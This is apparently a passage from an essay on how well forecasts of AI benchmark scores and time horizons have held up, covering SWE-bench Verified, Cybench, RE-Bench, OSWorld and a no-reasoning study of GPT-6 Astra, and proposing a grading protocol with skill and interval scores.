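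An earlier round had a similar result. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel forecast that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast for 2026 was clearly too low, but the jump is less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different ones.

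### A forecast about answers without reasoning

Another forecast, from *Think Fast* (2026), failed so quickly that the researchers ran out of suitable tasks. *Think Fast* measures how well models answer without writing out any reasoning first, on tasks that include maths, puzzles, and programming questions. None of these involve agent work, but the paper converts the results into a time horizon in the same way as METR. Based on models released between 2019 and April 2026, it estimated that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

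*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes running the tasks on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning). Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. Fitting the usual curve to the short-answer tasks gave a time horizon of 2.5 hours. Thousands of fits to resampled data gave a median of 7.2 hours, with no upper limit. The suite had too few long tasks to show where Astra begins to fail.

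The researchers therefore invented some. They added imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks, assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, and fitted the curve again:

| Tasks in the fit | Median 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Real tasks only | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| Three imaginary benchmarks, 4 to 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| Ten imaginary benchmarks, 2 to 96 hours | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |

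Removing the benchmarks on which Astra's scores barely varied gave an estimate of 9 minutes. The researchers' best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to 1 hour. AISI's estimate of 30 minutes, based on maths alone, falls within both ranges.

The upper end of this range comes mostly from assuming scores of zero. When a reader asked for evidence, the researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some shorter tasks, such as sudoku, and would surely fail a few very long benchmarks. That makes a score of zero plausible for 96-hour tasks, but much less plausible for 2-hour tasks. If Astra could solve half of the 2-hour tasks, its horizon would be far longer than the researchers estimated.

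The forecast was probably too slow, since every method puts Astra's horizon above 7 minutes, more than a year before 2028. How far Astra exceeded the forecast is unknown. The comparison with older models is also imperfect, because the researchers used a new prompt for Astra and took one answer per question instead of eight. Plain accuracy is better evidence that Astra improved. It did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with a median gain of 12 points. The 80% horizon was also much less sensitive to the imaginary tasks, at 1 minute without them and 1.5 minutes with ten.

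### Why forecasts miss

New training methods can change the slope of a trend. Most of the models that Pimpale and colleagues used had improved mainly through larger pretraining, and they warned that reasoning models such as o1 might make their forecasts too low. That may explain the results on Cybench and RE-Bench. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that METR's time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but predicts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been rapidly increasing the share of computation that goes to reinforcement learning, and can't keep doing so once that share is large. If so, extending the fast trend would make forecasts too high.

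A single new model can also mislead forecasters. OpenAI measured o3's FrontierMath score at about 25%, up from a previous best of 2%. Survey respondents who answered before this result gave forecasts that were much too low, and those who answered afterwards gave forecasts that were somewhat too high. The later respondents had started from too high a figure, because Epoch AI's tests decided the outcome and o3 scored at most 18.7% on them.

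Scores depend on spending per run as well as on release date. Extrapolating a curve fitted to release dates implicitly assumes that spending will keep growing as it did over the fitted period. If companies start to let agents reason for longer, scores will rise faster than the curve. A forecast for a fixed token budget avoids this problem but may not describe how people use the models.

Elicitation can change a model's score more than a year of progress does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with one harness and 62% with another, a difference of 29 points, while the forecast error for SWE-bench Verified was 6 points. The forecast for the best public harness combined both kinds of score in one curve, so part of its slope came from better harnesses. Extending the curve assumed that developers would keep finding improvements of that size.

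Scores can also run into a ceiling. The formula, the survey and the *AI 2027* scenario all predicted too much progress on SWE-bench Verified. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Even the forecaster listed tenth out of 413 in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* did worst on this benchmark, also by predicting too much progress. Most of the same forecasts were too low on Cybench, so general overconfidence about AI probably doesn't explain the errors.

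If OpenAI's later audit is right about faulty tasks, no agent could legitimately score above about 84%, which is below the forecasts of 85% to 88%. Epoch AI, writing before the audit, doubted that faults explained the shortfall, because earlier analyses had found errors in only 5% to 10% of the tasks and the models in its own tests had together solved 87%. Those results don't rule out the 84% limit, since models can pass some faulty tasks by remembering the answer. A few respondents also made impossible forecasts for RE-Bench, predicting scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for its seven problems.

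Forecasters also have to predict what companies will publish. Some respondents gave low forecasts for Cybench because they expected companies to hide high hacking scores that might attract regulators, but the companies published the high scores.

Sometimes a benchmark stops being a useful forecasting target. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, a month before Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach 90% on it. A score of 90% would now raise suspicions of contamination. OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the survey year, and about a tenth of its tasks depend on live websites. After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI revised the final OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6%, which raised the error of the survey's median forecast from 6 points to 13.

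### A protocol for forecasting agent scores

A forecaster should publish the forecast before the new models come out, along with enough detail for someone else to grade it. For example:

*The highest pass@1 on version 2.0 of the benchmark by 31 December 2027, among models on public sale, in harness H, with at most 2 million tokens per task and four runs per task. Median 70%, 80% interval 55% to 82%.*

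Forecasters should also publish which group will run the tests and how they will handle changes to the task set. They could save a copy of the original tasks and harness, or cancel the question if reviewers find faults in more than a stated share of the tasks. A forecaster interested in the best possible performance can make a second forecast that allows any harness and any budget, as Pimpale and colleagues did, but should grade the two forecasts separately.

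The backtest should split models by release date, with a gap as long as the real forecast period. To test a one-year forecast, the analyst can fit the method to models released by the end of 2024 and predict the best score at the end of 2025. Everything else in the calculation, including the choice of benchmarks and the principal components, must also use only information available by the end of 2024. Elo ratings need particular care because a rating downloaded today for an old model includes votes comparing it with newer models.

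Most benchmarks saturate so quickly that each allows only one or two separate tests of a one-year forecast, so the analyst needs many benchmarks. Trying six forecasting methods and keeping the best makes that method's error look smaller than it will be on new data. Measuring the error on a final period that was not used to choose the method gives a fairer estimate.

Every forecast needs a simple rival. The easiest assumes that the best score will stay where it is, and the improvement over that baseline is

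skill = 1 − (forecast error / baseline error)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one no better than the baseline has a skill of 0. For the 2025 forecasts, with the starting scores from the earlier table:

| Benchmark | Error if nothing changed | Skill, Pimpale and colleagues | Skill, survey median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 9.2 points | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Cybench | 47 points | 0.66 | 0.57 |
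| RE-Bench | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.94 |

All six forecasts beat the assumption of no change, but the SWE-bench forecasts did so only narrowly. The margin depends on the starting score. The formula's skill would be 0.76 if measured from 55%, the best score on SWE-bench Verified before o3. The forecaster should therefore write down the baseline in advance too.

A straight line is a harder baseline to beat. In the simple harness, GPT-4 Turbo solved 17.1% of SWE-bench Verified, and o1 solved 34.2% about 13 months later. A line through those two scores reaches 50% in January 2026, 4 points below the forecast that used Elo ratings and 17 models. With forecasts this close, even a comparable result from the same harness might not have shown which method was better. For time horizons, the equivalent baseline is a constant doubling time.

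The forecaster should grade the interval as well as the median. Counting how often intervals contain the outcome isn't enough, because someone can always succeed by making them very wide. The 95% range for reaching expert level on RE-Bench contained the outcome, but it covered almost eight years. The interval score penalises both width and misses. For an 80% interval it is

width + 10 × distance from the interval to the outcome

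where the distance is zero if the outcome lies inside. Lower scores are better. For other intervals, the multiplier is 2 divided by the probability left outside, so it is 40 for a 95% interval. With these multipliers, forecasters get the best score on average by stating the range they really believe. The 82% on Cybench would give three invented forecasts the following scores:

| 80% interval | Width | Penalty for missing | Interval score |
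|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 72% | 12 | 100 | 112 |
| 45% to 90% | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| 70% to 86% | 16 | 0 | 16 |

Respondents to the 2025 survey could also give 80% intervals. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. The share ranged from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. Each benchmark had at least 127 intervals, but these were all checked against a single outcome, so the survey tested calibration on only five outcomes. Forecasters would need to repeat the survey for several years to learn whether their intervals are reliable.
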